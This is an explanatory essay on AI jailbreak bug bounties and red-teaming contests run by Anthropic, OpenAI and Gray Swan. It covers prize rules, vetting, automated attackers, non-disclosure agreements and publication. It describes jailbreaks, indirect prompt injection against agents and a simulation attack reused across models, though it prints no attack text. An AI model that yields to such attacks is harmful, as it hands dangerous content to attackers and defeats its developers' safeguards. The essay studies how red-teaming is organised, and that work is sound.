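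Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays for each new universal jailbreak, not only the first, on a sliding scale based on how detailed and accurate the answers are. Unlike the 2024 programme, this gives hunters a reason to improve on a barely passing answer. But Anthropic alone decides what qualifies, so hunters can't estimate the reward in advance. Participants get free access to the current model for testing. The previous year's programme, described in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), gave participants unreleased classifiers so that the company could fix weaknesses before launch.

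OpenAI and Anthropic both choose who takes part. OpenAI invites people it already trusts and considers applications from researchers with experience in red-teaming, security or biology. Anthropic reviews applications as they arrive. Vetting limits who sees dangerous answers, but it also makes the participants less representative of the public, and people with unusual methods may lack the track record to get in.

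The companies differ most in what they publish. Anthropic has reported hours and outcomes for its first programme, for the public demonstration and for the bounty before Fable 5's launch. It also gave bounty testing a section in its report on the safeguards for its more capable models. OpenAI's bounty announcements give rules and rewards, but not hours, the number of participants or results from earlier rounds. By the reasoning above, outsiders can learn almost nothing about how robust OpenAI's models are from whether its prizes were claimed.

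The larger rewards in the news in November 2026 come from OpenAI's bounty for security flaws in its software, which is separate from its biosafety bounty. According to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026), the base reward is up to $100,000 for exceptional findings, and OpenAI pays extra for high-quality reports and to hunters with a good record. The top reward in the biosafety bounty is still $50,000.

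### How prize rules steer the search

Contests vary more than company bounties in what they pay for. One 2025 contest paid $200 for the shortest working prompt on each challenge. Others rank contestants on a leaderboard, pay the first person to break each target, or reward whoever breaks the most models.

| Rule | What it encourages | What may go unreported | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest prompt | Trimming an attack that already works | New methods that need many words or several turns | Inferred |
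| Leaderboard by number of successes | Reusing one method wherever it works | Slow work on a single hard target | Organisers measured the reuse; its cause is inferred |
| First break | Speed | A second, different weakness in the same target | Inferred |
| Number of models broken | Attacks that transfer | A serious weakness in only one model | Organisers measured the transfer; its cause is inferred |
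| Payment per answer above a pass mark | Partial successes, and answers that suit the grader | How much further an attack could go | Sharma and colleagues documented the gaming |

The shortest-prompt rule is sensible because a developer can learn more from a twelve-word jailbreak than from a two-page one. The short version shows which part of the attack matters. But once somebody holds the prize, a rival can take it most easily by cutting a word from a similar attack. A contestant with a short prompt may also do best to wait until just before the deadline to submit it, so that nobody has time to beat it. The organisers could therefore receive their most useful entries last.

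Paying for the first break encourages contestants to submit early, since someone else could win while they wait. It also removes the financial reason to keep working on a target once one person succeeds. Suppose a target has a common weakness and a rare one. The first contestant finds the common weakness and takes the money, and everyone else moves on to another target. The developer fixes the common weakness, but the rare one remains. Anthropic's demonstration partly avoided this problem by offering a separate prize for a universal method. The company also paid the other two winners, but decided to do so only after they had succeeded. If contestants had known about those payments in advance, more of them might have kept going after the first success.

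Scoring rules that count successful attacks or models broken reward templates that work widely. In the late-2025 injection contest, one contestant reused a simulation attack across many scenarios and models. A leaderboard would likely encourage this, but people also reuse good methods when there is no prize, so it is unclear from the contest how much the scoring contributed to the reuse.

Anthropic's first programme provides the best evidence that a payment rule changed what people submitted. Participants knew they needed half the detail of an unguarded answer, and many reached that threshold without the harmful content it was meant to measure. An attacker model trained with a weak judge fails in the same way. The programme had no comparison group with a different rule, so the size of the effect is unknown.

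### Fewer people, and their programs

In October 2026, Gray Swan opened its largest contest so far, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Contestants attack AI agents with indirect prompt injections. Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios every week until 2 November, which would give latecomers some that earlier contestants had not already broken.

Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, believes that the pool of able contestants has shrunk as the work has become more technical. The best performer in the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at persuading models. Fredrikson told Kahn that even now an undergraduate with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of practice. His account is informed but not independent, because Gray Swan's business depends on a supply of red-teamers.

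The company is trying to train replacements. The new Arena offers beginners' challenges between the main contests, certificates, and a route into professional testing for the best participants. These are rewards in themselves. Anthropic also published the names of its demonstration's winners, who can use the credit when they look for work. The money alone would rarely justify the effort. Anthropic's demonstration paid an average of about $15 for each hour people spent on it, and all of the money went to four entrants.

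Automation could make up for a shortage of people, but contests differ in how far they allow it. Sharma and colleagues' definition of a universal jailbreak includes automated methods, and some participants used other language models to develop attacks. Fully automated querying seems to have been rare, because leaving out requests sent faster than a person could manage changed the estimated total time by less than 150 hours. Gray Swan requires a human participant to operate each agent under test, and it bars anyone who ignores an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't. These rules require supervision, but they do not by themselves stop a contestant from having a model draft the attacks.

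Nobody has measured how automated entries affect payouts, but the effect likely depends on the prize rule. Suppose a contest pays $1,000 for the first break of each of 20 scenarios, and 50 equally skilled people take part. Each can expect to win $400. If one of them brings a program that breaks 15 of the scenarios first, the other 49 can expect about $100 each. The organiser still pays $20,000 and may get results sooner, but many of the 49 will not come back. If the contest instead paid for every success, the same program could use up the budget with variations on one attack.

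An organiser could run separate prizes for people and programs, or pay only for attacks unlike those it has already received. Separate prizes would be hard to enforce, because an organiser can usually only infer whether an entrant used a program, as in the Crucible study, and an entrant could slow the program down to pass as human.

### Secrecy and disclosure

Participants in OpenAI's and Anthropic's biosafety bounties must sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Anthropic lets participants say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to reveal the questions, details of the safeguards, or any jailbreak they find, even after the company has fixed it. Anthropic may keep, use and publish whatever they submit.

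Such terms could discourage the people a bounty is meant to attract. Academics who need to publish may decline to join, as may people who hope to build a reputation, because participants can name the programme but not show what they achieved in it. A hunter who believes the company has wrongly rejected a report cannot ask outsiders for a second opinion. Other developers don't learn of the jailbreaks either, though a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, makes the related argument that companies' own access programmes are a poor substitute for independent research, partly because they are not free of the companies' interests.

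Anthropic's stated reason for the agreement is to protect the programme's confidentiality, and OpenAI's announcements give no reason. Anthropic's draft severity scale implies a fuller one, which is that publishing a working jailbreak makes it more dangerous. A jailbreak that anyone can find online gets the highest score for discoverability, while one that a trusted reporter keeps secret can score zero. The danger is greatest for biological weapons, where even the questions might help someone.

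Yet the same document endorses the security community's view that responsible public disclosure of software vulnerabilities does more good than harm. The two positions are compatible if jailbreaks are harder to fix than software bugs. Publishing the details of a fixed bug shows users why they should update, but publishing a jailbreak method after a company has blocked one wording may help people find another that still works. This is a good reason to delay publication and withhold prompts, but a weaker reason to never disclose jailbreaks that no longer work in any form.

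Official channels also make claims easier to check. Participants in Anthropic's first programme had to supply message identifiers, which let the company retrieve the exact exchange and grade it again. Public claims come with no such record, so outsiders had little way to tell who was right when Anthropic disputed a researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. Kovacs reports that the company said some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information.

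People who do not want to join can report a universal jailbreak for biological threats through a form described in Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting*. Companies could publish more about their bounties without releasing any prompts. Anthropic's first paper gave the number of participants, the estimated hours, the pass mark, the results for each question and the total paid, and it blacked out the dangerous parts of its examples. If companies reported this much for every bounty, outsiders could judge how strongly an unclaimed prize suggests that a system is safe, and bounty hunters could decide whether to try for the prize.
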